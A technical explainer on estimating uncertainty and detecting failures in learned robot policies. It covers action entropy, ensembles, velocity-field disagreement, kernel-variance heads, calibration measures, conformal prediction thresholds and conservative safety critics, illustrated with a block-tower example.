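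Many newer policies produce samples of actions without giving their probabilities, so *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) estimates the entropy from a batch of samples. At each decision, the policy generates many candidate action sequences for the same observation. For every time step in the sequence, the method sorts the sampled values into bins and computes an entropy from the counts. It then adds up these entropies to get the *action-chunk entropy*. The method needs only one policy, but that policy has to generate a batch of sequences at each decision, when one would be enough to act.

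Entropy can be preferable to variance because demonstrators often have several good options. Suppose half of them steered around an obstacle on the left and half on the right. The variance of the sampled paths is large and grows with the obstacle's width, even though both paths are fine. The entropy stays at about 1 bit regardless of the width.

The spread of a policy's action distribution is mostly aleatoric. A policy that has learned two good paths round an obstacle has high entropy there, and more demonstrations would not reduce it. Entropy can also be zero in a scene the data never covered, if the policy is deterministic. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) explain in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* that many different functions can fit the same demonstrations, and that epistemic uncertainty comes mostly from not knowing which one is right. The output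 of a single function therefore cannot measure epistemic uncertainty.

Entropy can still correlate with missing data by accident. In simulated household tasks, Keller and colleagues found that a policy's actions spread more widely on tasks for which it had no demonstrations. The rank correlation between action-chunk entropy and a shortage of demonstrations was 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.21 after ten rounds of added demonstrations, when every task had at least some.

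### Disagreement between networks

Other estimators compare several functions that all fit the training data. *Monte Carlo dropout* gets these functions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. If an engineer leaves it on when the robot is in use and runs the same image through the network 20 times, each run gives a slightly different answer, and the spread of the answers is the uncertainty score. The method avoids training a second network, but each decision takes 20 runs.

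An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained separately, from different random starting points or with the data in a different order. Dense data make the networks agree, but they can differ where there are no data. Each additional network requires more computation for training and running. Van Amersfoort and colleagues consider the repeated runs impractical for real-time decisions, although that depends on the size of the network and the number of runs.

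A policy can use disagreement between models to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose two models each predict a 50% chance that a block will stick. Their average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and none of this is epistemic because the models agree. If one model instead predicts 10% and the other 90%, the average and its entropy are the same, but each model's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits come from the disagreement and are the epistemic part.

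An ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer. Keller and colleagues note that separately trained networks often converge to similar functions, and that the spread of their predictions sometimes follows noise in the data more closely than gaps in it. Rocha and colleagues use the example of a *radial chirp*, a wave whose ripples change spacing with distance from the centre. A model that had found the exact rule could answer 56.3% of the distant test questions from the training data alone. Ensembles gave confident wrong answers to those questions, which ranked as the most uncertain under scores based on distance from the data.

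Rocha and colleagues count this against the distance scores too, because the training data already determined the answers. But the distance scores were the more useful warning for a robot that runs ordinary networks, since those networks were wrong there.

### Velocity-field disagreement

For continuous movements, comparing networks takes more work than comparing two percentages. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, derived a score for policies that use *flow matching*, as many current VLAs do. Such a policy starts with random numbers x and moves them in small steps until they form a sequence of actions. A network supplies the direction and speed of each step:

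x(s + δ) = x(s) + δ × v(x(s), s, y)

Here y is the observation, v is the *velocity field*, and s runs from 0 to 1. With δ = 0.1, there are ten steps. The variable s measures progress in computing the action, and the robot does not move while s increases.

The quantity they want is the *mutual information* between the action and the network's weights. It is the calculation from the sticking block in general form, for M policies with action distributions p₁ to p_M and average distribution p̄:

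I ≈ H(p̄) − (1/M) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) = (1/M) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. KL(p ‖ q) is the average of log(p/q) over draws from p, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The average distribution p̄ is awkward to handle, so they replace it with comparisons between pairs of policies:

(1/M) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) ≤ (1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ KL(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ)

This holds because a distribution's divergence from a mixture is never more than its average divergence from the mixture's parts. The bound can be loose. For the two models that predict 10% and 90%, the disagreement is 0.53 bits and the bound is 1.27 bits. If the models agree completely, the disagreement and the bound are both zero.

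Calculating KL for two flow policies would normally require the probability density of each action, which is too expensive for long action sequences. Römer and colleagues proved that, under certain regularity conditions, the velocities are enough:

KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) × E‖v₁ − v₂‖² ds

The expectation E is over points on the paths that policy 1 follows. To compute the score, a program starts from random noise and follows policy 1. At each step it evaluates both velocity fields at the same point, squares the difference and multiplies the square by s/(1 − s). It averages the results over the steps and over several random starts, then does the same along the paths of policy 2. The *velocity-field disagreement* is the average score over all pairs of different policies.

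The weight s/(1 − s) makes disagreement count most when the action is nearly complete. It is 0 at the start, 1 halfway and 9 at the last of the ten steps, where s = 0.9. If two policies' velocities differ by the same amount at every step, the last step contributes about 47% of the score.

The theorem is exact, but the score is approximate because it uses learned velocity fields, ten steps and, in most of the experiments, only two policies. It is better suited to ranking situations than to measuring uncertainty in bits. To avoid pretraining twice, Römer and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained policy twice, with the data in different orders. Both policies can therefore inherit the same limitations from pretraining. If neither can represent a lean, their outputs are unlikely to differ because a tower is leaning.

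In tests on a real arm, using two policies added 89 milliseconds to each decision, making it 1.53 times as long as with one policy alone. Using four added 251 milliseconds. A reduced version, which compared two policies at a single step from a single random start, added 32 milliseconds. The second policy could also be replaced with a copy of the first that had small random changes to its weights. This added 29 milliseconds and was somewhat less accurate at detecting failures.

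### Novelty and distance in feature space

Some estimators leave out the policy's actions and check only whether the observation resembles the training data. The 2025 paper in which Römer and colleagues introduced action-chunk entropy also uses *random network distillation*, which works as follows. An engineer creates a network with random weights and never trains it. A second network then learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations from successful runs. The random outputs mean nothing in themselves, but the second network can match them only where it has had practice. The score for an observation o is the remaining error:

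score(o) = ‖predictor(o) − random target(o)‖

Both networks take the policy's own features as input, so a small set of successful runs is enough to train the predictor. The method adds one short training job and a pass through two small networks at each decision. The score will not identify an unfamiliar scene if the policy's features have collapsed, or if the predictor happens to match the target network outside its training data.

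A more direct method is to store the features of the training observations and measure how far a new observation is from them. He and colleagues do this in a robot policy that looks up the nearest training image and replays the actions paired with it. If the nearest image is too far away, the system flags the observation as unfamiliar. The measurement adds little computation, because the policy has to find the nearest image anyway. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) reviews many estimators of this family, which need only one run of one network. It warns that feature collapse makes detection from high-level features impossible.

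### The kernel-variance head

Keller and colleagues turned distance in feature space into an estimator that an engineer can attach to a finished VLA without changing it. They run observations from the demonstrations through the frozen policy and store the embeddings Z = (z₁, …, z_N). The uncertainty of a new observation with embedding z is then

u(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

with

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / (2ℓ²))

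The *kernel* k measures similarity. It is 1 for identical embeddings and falls toward 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the *bandwidth* ℓ. The term k(z, Z) lists the similarities between the new observation and each stored one, and K is the table of similarities among the stored ones. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that allows for noise. The subtracted term measures how well the stored observations cover the new one. The inverse of K keeps ten near-copies of one observation from counting as ten separate pieces of evidence.

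The formula comes from *Gaussian processes*, which are probability distributions over functions. Here the distribution favours functions that give similar outputs for similar inputs. Before any data, the variance of the function's value is 1 everywhere. The score u(z) is the variance that remains at z after measuring the function at all the stored points.

With one stored point and a negligible λ, K is just 1. If the new observation is at distance d from that point, the formula becomes

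u = 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)

The estimated uncertainty is about 0 at the stored point, 0.63 one bandwidth away and 0.98 two bandwidths away. Additional stored points nearby lower it further. For a query one bandwidth from the first point, a second stored point at the same distance on the opposite side reduces the uncertainty from 0.63 to 0.35.

The formula does not include actions, successes or failures. If the single stored observation shows a tower just before it collapsed, the score there is still 0, as it would be if the pull had gone perfectly. Because the score measures coverage rather than risk, a score of 0.63 is not a 63% probability and cannot replace p, the probability of disaster, in a rule about when to act. Keller and colleagues note that a low score does not establish that the policy has learned to act successfully, and that an unfamiliar observation can be harmless.

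The formula does not use outcomes, so a new demonstration can lower the score without retraining. The engineer adds the demonstration's embedding to the store and recalculates, and the score drops for the demonstrated observation and similar ones.

The score also depends on where in the policy the embedding comes from. Keller and colleagues tested two versions on SmolVLA, a small VLA. Their *context head* averages the vision-language network's final features for each camera and for the instruction, then appends eight numbers that describe the robot's position. Their *decoder head* takes features from the part of the policy that generates the actions, near the end of the flow. Both rescale the features first so that features with large ranges do not dominate the distances.

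They then checked whether the scores separated altered starting scenes from normal ones in simulated household tasks. When they moved the main camera by 4 centimetres and 6 degrees, the AUROC was 0.84 for the context head, 0.89 for the decoder head and 0.79 for velocity-field disagreement. All three detected an instruction in German almost perfectly.

A 3-centimetre error in the reported position of the gripper was much harder to detect. The context head scored 0.50, which is chance, and the other two scored 0.62. A separate head that read only the position data scored 1.00. The context head probably missed the error because the position makes up eight of its 2,888 input numbers. But separate heads can miss a mismatch between inputs. When the instruction named objects from another task that were absent from the scene, every head that read a single raw input scored 0.50, because the instruction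 and the scene were each familiar. The decoder head, which reads features that combine the two, scored 1.00.

The kernel heads also took much less computing time than velocity-field disagreement with two policies:

| Estimator | Policies needed | Added time per round of new demonstrations | Time to score 500 starting scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context head | 1 | 1.0 GPU-minute | 0.8 GPU-minutes |
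| Decoder head | 1 | 12.0 GPU-minutes | 8.9 GPU-minutes |
| Velocity-field disagreement | 2 | 43.8 GPU-minutes | 38.8 GPU-minutes |

Scoring with the context head was therefore up to about 50 times faster. Fine-tuning the second policy took most of the 43.8 minutes, and that policy had already needed about four GPU-hours of training. The speedup would probably be larger for a bigger VLA, because a second policy would need more compute to train. It may be much smaller on a moving robot, because the reduced ensemble that Römer and colleagues ran on their arm added only 32 milliseconds per decision, whereas the ensemble in this comparison took over four seconds per scene.

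The kernel head takes longer to set up as the amount of stored data grows. Scoring only the starting scenes took about 1,500 stored observations. To score scenes during a task, Keller and colleagues stored every tenth frame of the demonstrations, about 10,000 in total. The exact calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of stored observations, so a store ten times larger would take about a thousand times as long to set up. Very large datasets therefore need an approximation, and some approximations make the uncertainty score unreliable. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested a fast one, called random Fourier features, on a simple curve. With 1,000 training points, it gave wide uncertainty in a gap in the data. With a million points, all still outside the gap, the uncertainty there had almost disappeared. They avoided this with a different approximation, which summarises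 the data in a small set of representative points. Keller and colleagues suggest the same approach for larger stores.

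## What it means for an uncertainty estimate to be calibrated

Researchers use "calibrated" to mean three different things about an uncertainty estimate: that its stated probabilities match how often the event happens, that its scores are higher where failures are more common, or that a threshold on it keeps some error rate below a promised level. An estimate can meet one of these standards and fail another, so an engineer has to establish which ones it meets before a robot acts on it.

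### Matching frequencies

The usual definition in machine learning concerns probabilities. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as

P(success | stated confidence = c) = c

for every c. If an arm reports an 80% chance of success before each of many runs, it should succeed in 80% of them.

The *expected calibration error* measures departures from this. An engineer sorts N runs by stated confidence, splits them into groups, and computes

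Σ (runs in group / N) × |success rate in group − average confidence in group|

The result depends on the number of runs. Zollo and Zemel split 500 simulated runs into 12 groups of about 42. If the true success rate in a group is 80%, the observed rate will typically be off by about six percentage points by chance.

The *Brier score* avoids grouping. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. The score improves when forecasts match observed frequencies and when runs that turn out differently get different forecasts. *Log loss* penalizes near-certain forecasts more heavily when they are wrong. A failed run with a stated confidence of 99% adds 0.98 to the Brier total and 4.6 to the log-loss total. At 99.99%, the Brier penalty is still about 1, while the log-loss penalty doubles to 9.2.

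### Ranking failures above successes

AUROC and the *Spearman correlation* depend only on the order of the scores, so halving every score changes neither. The Spearman correlation replaces two sets of numbers with their ranks and compares those. It is 1 if the orders agree completely, 0 if they show no consistent relation and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose a robot arm pulls ten blocks from a tower, and the tower falls twice. Score A gives a 20% chance of collapse for every pull. Score B gives 1% for the eight pulls that leave the tower standing and 2% for the two that bring it down. The last row shows the B scores after a new lamp raises each one by one percentage point.

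| Score | Tower stands (8 pulls) | Tower falls (2 pulls) | Calibration error | AUROC | Alarm above | False alarms | Collapses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.5 | 20% | 0 of 8 | 0 of 2 |
| B | 1% | 2% | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1% | 0 of 8 | 2 of 2 |
| B, new lamp | 2% | 3% | 0.21 | 1.0 | 1% | 8 of 8 | 2 of 2 |

Score A matches the frequency of collapse exactly, but it doesn't help the robot decide which block to leave alone. Score B perfectly separates the pulls that cause a collapse from those that don't, but a robot that treated its 2% as the actual probability of collapse would badly underestimate the danger. The lamp doesn't change the order of the scores, but the threshold no longer works.

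Score B is easier to repair than score A. *Platt scaling* uses recorded runs with known outcomes, which must include failures, to fit an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. The curve normally preserves the order of the scores, so it can correct B's numbers without changing its ranking. It can't help A, which gives every pull the same score.

This happens with real policies too. When Zollo and Zemel averaged a policy's confidence over all the steps so far, the average was better at distinguishing failed runs from successful ones, but its calibration error was generally worse.

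Whether a robot needs accurate probabilities or only a good ranking depends on the decision. A robot that may ask for help in five runs out of every hundred only needs to rank the runs well enough to ask in the right five. A robot that acts only when the probability of disaster is below h/D, where h is the loss from holding back and D is the loss from the disaster, needs probabilities that are accurate near that limit. If the limit is 1%, estimating 40% when the true probability is 60% doesn't change the action, but estimating 0.5% when it is 3% makes the robot act when it should hold back.

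### Conformal prediction

When robotics researchers promise an error rate, they usually get it from *conformal prediction*. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a version for detecting outliers, which could be applied to a robot arm.

1. Choose a score that should be higher when something is wrong, and stop changing both the score and the policy.
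2. Carry out n new runs under normal conditions and record the highest score in each.
3. Sort these n numbers from smallest to largest.
4. Pick a tolerable false-alarm rate α and set the threshold at the k-th smallest number, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. In use, raise an alarm whenever the score exceeds the threshold.

With 99 runs and α = 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the next run is of the same kind as the first 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten places, so the probability is 10%. This argument works for any score, even a bad one.

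With 20 runs and α = 1%, k is 21 × 0.99 = 20.79, which rounds up to 21. There are only 20 scores, so no finite threshold carries the guarantee. The formal threshold is infinite, and the alarm never sounds. A 1% level needs at least 99 runs. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used 19 successful runs at a 5% level in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. Nineteen is the smallest number that works at that level, and it puts the threshold at the highest score.

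The n + 1 matters when there are few runs. With 20 runs and a 10% level, the uncorrected 90% mark is the 18th score, which a new run exceeds with probability 3/21, or 14%. The corrected formula gives the 19th score, which a new run exceeds with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the uncorrected version, so it describes its error level as approximate.

Even the corrected rate is an average over the sets of runs the engineer might have collected. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the actual false-alarm rate for a single set. With 99 runs and a 10% level, the rate lies between about 5% and 17% for 95% of sets. With 19 runs and a 5% level, there is a 14% chance that it exceeds 10%. They suggest about 1,000 calibration examples, which at a 10% level typically keeps the rate between 8% and 12%.

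The guarantee also averages over kinds of situation. If one run in ten takes place at dusk, a detector could raise an alarm in every dusk run and in no others, and its false-alarm rate would still be 10%. An engineer can calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of situation, but each threshold then needs its own calibration runs. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) uses this approach because no finite set of data can support a useful guarantee for every individual input.

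### Which error the guarantee covers

Every calibration run in this procedure was a normal one. The guarantee is therefore

P(alarm | the run is like the calibration runs) ≤ α

and it bounds false alarms. The rate of missed dangers is a different quantity, P(no alarm | the run is dangerous). No dangerous run entered the calculation, so this rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. If the score were a random number, the threshold would still produce false alarms in 10% of normal runs, exactly as promised, and it would miss 90% of dangers.

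Lowering α from 10% to 1% raises the threshold, so the robot gives fewer false alarms but misses more dangers. A "99% guarantee" therefore protects less against missed dangers than a 90% one. Seo and colleagues state that their guarantee applies only to familiar data, and that it covers the detection of unfamiliar predictions rather than the safety of the whole filter.

An engineer who wants to bound missed dangers has to calibrate on dangerous cases. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, do this for a system that warns drivers and for a robot that grasps objects. They collect situations that turned out to be unsafe, score each one, and set the threshold so that

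P(warning | the situation is unsafe) ≥ 1 − ε

For ε = 5%, they find about 30 unsafe examples are enough in practice. The false-alarm rate now has no guarantee. A random score, for example, would have to raise an alarm in 95% of safe situations to catch 95% of unsafe ones.

The first method never raises an alarm if it has too few normal runs, whereas the method of Luo and colleagues always raises one if it has too few unsafe runs. Luo and colleagues also prove a limit for any warning rule that uses only the order of the scores and has to work for every distribution. With nine recorded unsafe situations and a guaranteed miss rate of 5%, such a rule must raise an alarm in at least half of all safe situations.

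Obtaining the unsafe examples is difficult in practice. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) show a person recordings or simulations of a policy, and the person stops each run when it looks unsafe. The system then warns when the robot comes within a set distance of any flagged state, with the distance chosen by conformal prediction. About 25 flagged runs can be enough. But the guaranteed miss rate applies to future errors drawn from the same source as the flagged ones, so it may not hold for collapses caused by cracked blocks if nobody has ever flagged one.

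Luo and colleagues point out that catching 30 dangers out of 30 would not establish that a fixed warning system has a miss rate below 5%, because a system that misses exactly 5% has a 21% chance of doing the same. A conformal method can still give a 5% guarantee from 30 examples because the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It averages over possible calibration sets and applies to one new case at a time, so several misses can occur together. That may satisfy a driver who will meet one such emergency in a lifetime, but Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet.

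### Exchangeability and new surroundings

The counting argument requires the new run to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that all orderings of the 100 runs are equally likely. Independent runs from an unchanging process satisfy this. As a rough check, if someone could pick the latest run out of a shuffled pile of the 100 recordings because the room looks different, the runs are not exchangeable.

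In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) set thresholds for a two-armed robot's failure detectors using successful runs in familiar settings. They then had the robot fold a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula lying nearby, or clean up a spill with a towel of a new colour. Most of the detectors got worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Thresholds set in the new surroundings worked better, but computing them requires several successful runs there first.

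In that case the error was on the cautious side. A change that lowered the scores would have suppressed alarms instead. The alarm is supposed to sound when exchangeability fails, since that is how it detects unfamiliar states, but it cannot distinguish a harmless change, such as a new lamp, from a real problem, such as a leaning tower.

Steps within a run are not exchangeable either, because each depends on the one before. The procedure above keeps one number per run because calibrating on whole runs solves this problem. Römer and colleagues also use the highest score in each run. The guarantee then covers the whole run, which is what an operator cares about. A 1% false-alarm rate at each step would be much less useful, because over 200 steps, if the errors were independent, 87% of good runs would contain at least one false alarm. Seo and colleagues use a looser rule that tolerates a small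 fraction of high scores within a run, so that one noisy estimate does not decide the result.

Caution can break exchangeability. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) explains that a threshold calibrated under one policy isn't directly valid for the next, because the new policy takes the robot to different states. It adds a margin for how far the policy change could move the score. A filter that changes the robot's actions and lets it continue has this problem, but an alarm that stops the robot avoids it, because everything before the first alarm happens as it did during calibration.

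Other methods allow for gradual change. Angelopoulos and Bates describe one that gives more weight to recent calibration runs. In terms of false alarms, the bound becomes

P(false alarm) ≤ α + 2 Σ wᵢεᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of calibration run i, and εᵢ is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. If every εᵢ is 5%, a promised bound of 10% becomes about 20%. If every εᵢ is 45%, it becomes about 100%, which is uninformative. In practice, nobody knows these differences in advance. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) derives a similar bound by assuming that prediction errors change gradually from one state to another. That may be reasonable for a car on a slightly wetter road, but a tower's response to a pull changes abruptly at the point where it tips.

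*Adaptive conformal inference* adjusts the alarm threshold during use. For a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the system could raise the threshold by nine units after each false alarm and lower it by one unit after each normal step without an alarm. These changes balance only if one normal step in ten produces a false alarm, so the long-run rate settles at 10% even if conditions change. This does not guarantee the rate at the next step. *CoSMO* (2026), a method for robot navigation with delayed feedback, gives a bound for the current step by also assuming a limit on how fast the distribution of scores can change. If that limit is 0.5 percentage points per step and feedback arrives ten steps late, the bound loosens by five points, plus a term for the overlap between successive observations.

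This kind of learning suits false alarms because they do little harm. Tuning a threshold against missed dangers in the same way would require the robot to miss some, and each miss could cause an accident.

### How many alarms are real

How often a detector's alarms are right depends on how common dangerous runs are, as well as on its error rates. Suppose 2% of runs are dangerous, and the detector catches 80% of those and gives false alarms in 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 runs, 20 are dangerous, and the detector catches 16 of them. It also raises 49 false alarms among the other 980, so only 16 of its 65 alarms, or about one in four, are right.

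Published tests of failure detectors seldom use a set of runs in which failures are rare. Huang and colleagues tested their surgical detector on 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. Using the wrist camera, it caught 95.6% of the failures with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, so more than 99% of its alarms were real. If only 2% of runs had failed, the same detection and false-alarm rates would mean that about 44% of its alarms were real.

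Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a failure detector when failures are rare. The detector in the example is right in 94.7% of runs, while one that never raises an alarm is right in 98%. Many robotics papers therefore report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successes that don't. It is 87.5% for the detector in the example and 50% for the one that never raises an alarm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a failure as caught if the warning comes at any point in the run, which could be after the tower has fallen, so it also reports how early the first warning came.

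A detector can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. In the example, the chance of danger is 25% after an alarm and 0.4% (4 in 935) without one. If a disaster is 100 times as bad as a pause, the robot should pause when the chance of danger exceeds 1%, so it should pause after an alarm and continue otherwise. Counting each pause as one unit of harm, the 65 pauses do 65 units of harm and prevent up to 1,600, provided that pausing is safe. If a disaster were only twice as bad as a pause, the same pauses would do more harm than they prevented.

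### Checking a rare failure

Probabilities as small as 1% are hard to verify. If a robot fails in 1% of runs, its chance of completing n runs without a failure is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. Supporting a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence therefore takes about 300 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the requirement rises to 473 runs. Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

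Xu and colleagues evaluated their detectors on only about 50 real-hardware runs per task because each run takes so much human time. Fifty runs without an error would support a claim that the error rate is below about 6%. Zollo and Zemel used only simulation because they considered it too expensive to collect enough real-robot data for a meaningful study of calibration error.

The rate of missed dangers is even harder to check, because only dangerous runs count toward it. To support a miss rate below 1%, the detector has to catch the danger in every one of about 300 dangerous runs. If 2% of runs are dangerous, the robot has to complete about 15,000 runs to encounter that many. The calculation assumes that the policy, the detector and the surroundings stay the same. After an update to the policy, the earlier runs are no longer direct evidence about the new policy.

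### Conservative estimates

Researchers who call an estimate of danger *conservative* usually mean that it is deliberately biased toward overstating the danger. If the estimated chance of collapse is 5% for pulls that bring down a block tower 1% of the time, the estimate is conservative, but it is also miscalibrated by four percentage points if calibration means matching frequencies.

The rule for acting already accounts for how bad a disaster would be, so overestimating its probability adds more caution. If a disaster is 100 times as bad as a pause, the robot should pause when the probability of disaster exceeds 1%. If it multiplies every probability by five before applying that limit, it will behave as if a disaster were 500 times as bad. An engineer who wants that much caution could keep the probabilities accurate and raise the stated severity of a disaster, which would make the choice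 easier for other people to examine.

Inflating every probability by the same factor doesn't change which situations rank as most dangerous, but inflating only those for unfamiliar states does. Adjusting a single penalty could not change the ranking in this way. The new ranking is better only if unfamiliar states are more dangerous than the original estimate implied.

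## Safety critics that overestimate the chance of failure

Engineers can train a safety critic to overestimate the chance of failure, instead of inflating its estimates after training. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* for robots that learn by trial and error, because a half-trained policy can wreck the robot before learning anything useful. Their method changes one part of how an ordinary safety critic learns.

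### Learning risk from a yes-or-no signal

An ordinary safety critic learns from a signal c, which is 1 if the robot has just failed and 0 otherwise. For an arm pulling blocks out of a tower, c becomes 1 when the tower falls. After each step, training moves the critic's estimate Q(s, a), the risk of action a in state s, toward a target:

target = c + (1 − c) × γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. This is a *Bellman update*. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) use it for a robot arm that learns to insert a USB plug. They note that on real hardware c can come from force limits, forbidden regions or a person's annotations.

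The update passes estimates of risk from later actions back to earlier ones. If an action brings the tower down, its target is 1. If a pull always leads to that action, the target for the pull is γ, or 0.99, and the target for the step before it is about 0.98. The critic can therefore learn that loosening a certain block is dangerous even though nothing falls while the arm loosens it.

Discounting makes Q lower than the probability that the robot will ever fail, because distant failures count for little. If a robot has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step, it has a 39% chance of failing within 500 steps, but with γ = 0.99 the correct value of Q is only about 9%. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park et al., 2025) points out that without the discount, every state would get the same value, because a robot that runs forever will usually fail eventually from any state.

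Errors also spread to earlier steps, because an estimate that is too low becomes part of the target for the previous step. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that an ordinary critic severely underestimated the cost of unsafe behaviour, and that the policy trained with it often broke its safety limit. Choosing the action that looks safest makes underestimates more likely. Suppose ten actions each carry a 10% risk, and the critic's estimates are typically off by three percentage points in either direction. The lowest estimate will then average about 5.4%, or about 2.5% if there are 100 such actions.

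*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains why bias in a critic's estimates matters more for risk than for reward. A policy that maximizes reward only needs the critic to rank actions correctly, so underestimating every action's reward by the same amount does no harm. But a safety limit is a fixed number, so underestimating every action's risk lets dangerous actions pass.

### Reversing conservative Q-learning

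Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapted *conservative Q-learning*, a method for learning from recorded data. That method lowers the estimated reward of actions that the data do not support, so that the policy does not chase imaginary rewards. They reversed the sign, which raises the estimated risk of such actions instead. Their critic minimises

α × (average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the current policy's actions) + ½ × average of (Q − target)²

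The last term is the ordinary Bellman update. The term with α lowers the estimates for actions in the robot's stored experience and raises them for actions the current policy would take in the same states. A larger α shifts the estimates more.

If the critic could set every value separately, the minimum for a given target would be

Q(s, a) = target + α × (π(a|s) / D(a|s) − 1)

where π(a|s) is how often the current policy takes the action in state s, and D(a|s) is its share of the recorded actions there. Suppose the arm pulled straight in 80% of its recorded attempts at a certain block and twisted in the other 20%, but the policy now does each half the time. With α = 0.1, the estimated risk of twisting rises by 15 percentage points, while that of pulling straight falls by 3.75. If the true risk of a straight pull is 5%, the "conservative" critic puts it at 1.25%.

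The estimate in this example is still 5.6 points too high when averaged over the policy's own actions. The formula guarantees that this average is never lower than the target, but it doesn't guarantee this for any single action. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) also notes that the method guarantees an overestimate only in expectation.

Both averages in the α term use states the robot has already visited. The objective therefore raises the estimated risk of untried actions in familiar states but does not directly affect the estimate for states missing from the data. An arm that has encountered only upright towers gets no training signal about leaning ones, so its critic will be cautious about them only if the network happens to generalise that way.

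Safety critics may instead underestimate the chance of failure in unfamiliar situations. Kang and colleagues found that the outputs of many networks drift toward the average training label on unfamiliar inputs. If a robot seldom fails, its average risk is low, so a critic that behaved like those networks would rate an unfamiliar hazard, such as a leaning tower, as fairly safe. They did not test critics, so this remains a guess.

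*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) proposes a training objective that raises the critic's estimated costs for unfamiliar combinations of state and action, as well as for those already identified as unsafe. Training therefore requires examples of unfamiliar combinations, and designers still have to decide where to get them. The critic may not be cautious about kinds of unfamiliar combinations that the examples leave out.

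### Choosing among 100 actions

When the robot is running, the policy proposes an action and the critic estimates its risk. If the estimate is above a threshold ε, the system draws another action from the same policy. Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap this at 100 draws. The robot executes the action with the lowest estimate, even if that estimate is above ε.

Taking the least bad action prevents the robot from waiting forever, but it also means the robot always acts, because the system has no separate fallback such as stopping or asking for help. If the arm's policy proposes 100 ways to pull a block and each would bring down the tower, the arm still carries out one of them.

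The threshold changes during training according to

ε = (1 − γ) × (χ − recent failure rate)

where χ is the *failure limit*, the highest acceptable chance of failure per run. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, an action passes only if its estimated risk is at most 0.02%. If the recent failure rate is above 3%, the threshold is negative, and no genuine probability can pass. The robot then simply takes the lowest-scoring of its 100 candidates. This is likely to be common early in training, when the robot fails often and the critic is at its least accurate.

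The critic also affects how the policy learns. Training rewards the policy for doing the task and subtracts a penalty for estimated risk, with a weight that rises when the risk exceeds the limit. Training also limits how much the policy can change in one update, because the critic's estimates for the old policy may be wrong for a very different new one.

### The bound on failures

Bharadhwaj and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the new policy's chance of failure after each update is at most

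χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × A/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates risk. The step limit δ restricts how far the policy can move, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The *worst-case advantage* A is the largest difference, at any state, between the average risk of the new policy's actions and that of the old policy's.

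They used γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. Suppose that A is 0.01, so that switching policies never changes the risk of the next action by more than one percentage point. The last term is then

√0.02 × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 ≈ 14

A probability can't exceed 1, so a bound of 14 is uninformative unless the overestimate is large. To bring the bound down to the failure limit, the average overestimate has to be about 14 percentage points, even though the worst-case advantage is only one. With a critic that overestimated risk by that much, almost no action would pass a threshold of 0.02%. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge the conflict. Without a cap on the number of draws, a very large overestimate would stop the robot from acting at all.

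The guarantee in their appendix requires even more. They cap the critic's output at 1 and replace the unknown A with 2, an upper bound. The average overestimate must then be above about 28, which is impossible under that cap. Lowering that requirement to 1 would take a step limit nearly 800 times smaller than theirs, and the policy would learn very slowly.

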